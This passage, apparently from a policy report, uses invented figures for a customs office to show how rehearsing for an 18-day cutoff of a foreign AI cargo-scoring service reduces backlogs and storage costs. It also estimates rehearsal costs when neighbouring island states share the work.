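In the invented state, a foreign AI service scores about 2,000 consignments a month, or 67 a day, and picks out those that an officer can release after a quick look. Officials wrote in their list of functions that customs could manage without it for two weeks. Suppose the supplier's government then blocks the service for 18 days, as long as the American controls on Fable 5 lasted in June 2026, while the system that records declarations and collects duty keeps running.

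In this example, which uses invented figures, staff at an office that has never rehearsed spend four days arguing over which cargo to open and clear 20 consignments a day. They then settle into a manual routine and clear 60 a day. An office that has rehearsed keeps a weekly printout of past scores by importer and type of goods. Its staff clear 40 consignments on the first day and 65 a day after that. Once the service is back, either office can clear 90 a day.

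| | Never rehearsed | Rehearsed |
|---|---|---|
| Consignments arriving in 18 days | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Consignments cleared | 920 | 1,145 |
| Backlog on day 18 | 280 | 55 |
| Days to clear the backlog afterwards | 12 | 3 |
| Importers' storage costs, at $50 per consignment per day | $266,000 | $39,000 |

Two-thirds of the unrehearsed office's backlog builds up in the first four days, before anyone has agreed on a method, and this is the part a rehearsal can most easily remove. The two-week estimate is also too long if the port's yard has room for only 200 delayed consignments. The yard would then fill up on day six, so the entry in the list should say five or six days.

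Errors need a separate check. With the scores, officers would open 120 high-scoring consignments over 18 days and find violations in 18 of them, at the 15% rate used earlier for this office. If only 10% of the consignments they choose themselves contain violations, they find 12 and miss six. Officers can measure this difference without switching off the service by picking cargo by hand for a month before seeing the scores, opening both selections, and comparing the results.

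### Finding the time

An office with three overworked people is more likely to rehearse if it shares the work with neighbouring states. Suppose a first rehearsal takes 32 staff days, with 10 for writing the scenario, forms and record sheets, 6 for setting up the software that blocks the model and logs the times, 8 for running the exercise, 5 for marking the results and 3 for fixing the worst fault. Ten states could share the writing, software and marking, which together take 21 days. Each would then spend about 13 days, mostly on running the exercise and fixing the fault, which each state must do itself.

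At $200 a day, the 13 days needed for the rehearsal cost $2,600. In the customs example, the rehearsal would save about $227,000 in storage costs if the service were lost for 18 days, so it pays for itself if the yearly chance of such a loss is above about 1.1%. A state working alone would spend $6,400, so the chance would have to be above 2.8%. Importers receive most of the saving, which may be why treasuries rarely pay for rehearsals. A chamber of commerce might agree to share the cost.

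Much of the shared material already exists. Many small states run ASYCUDA, so Vanuatu's forms and plan could serve as a first draft for other islands. The World Customs Organization has published guidelines on preparing for, responding to and recovering from disruptions (WCO). In 2022 the Central American customs committee activated a regional contingency plan while Costa Rica's system was down. Australia has offered to help Papua New Guinea run a national cybersecurity exercise, according to Biometric Update. The organisers could add the loss of a cloud or AI supplier to the scenario at little cost.

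Neighbouring states should hold at least one rehearsal on the same day. A regional team of three can help one island rebuild after an attack or a storm, but a supplier that cuts off foreigners would cut off all the islands at once, and ten governments would call the same three people. A joint rehearsal would show how long the last government would wait for an answer. Until the team can help all ten at once, each state should assume it will be on its own for the first few days.
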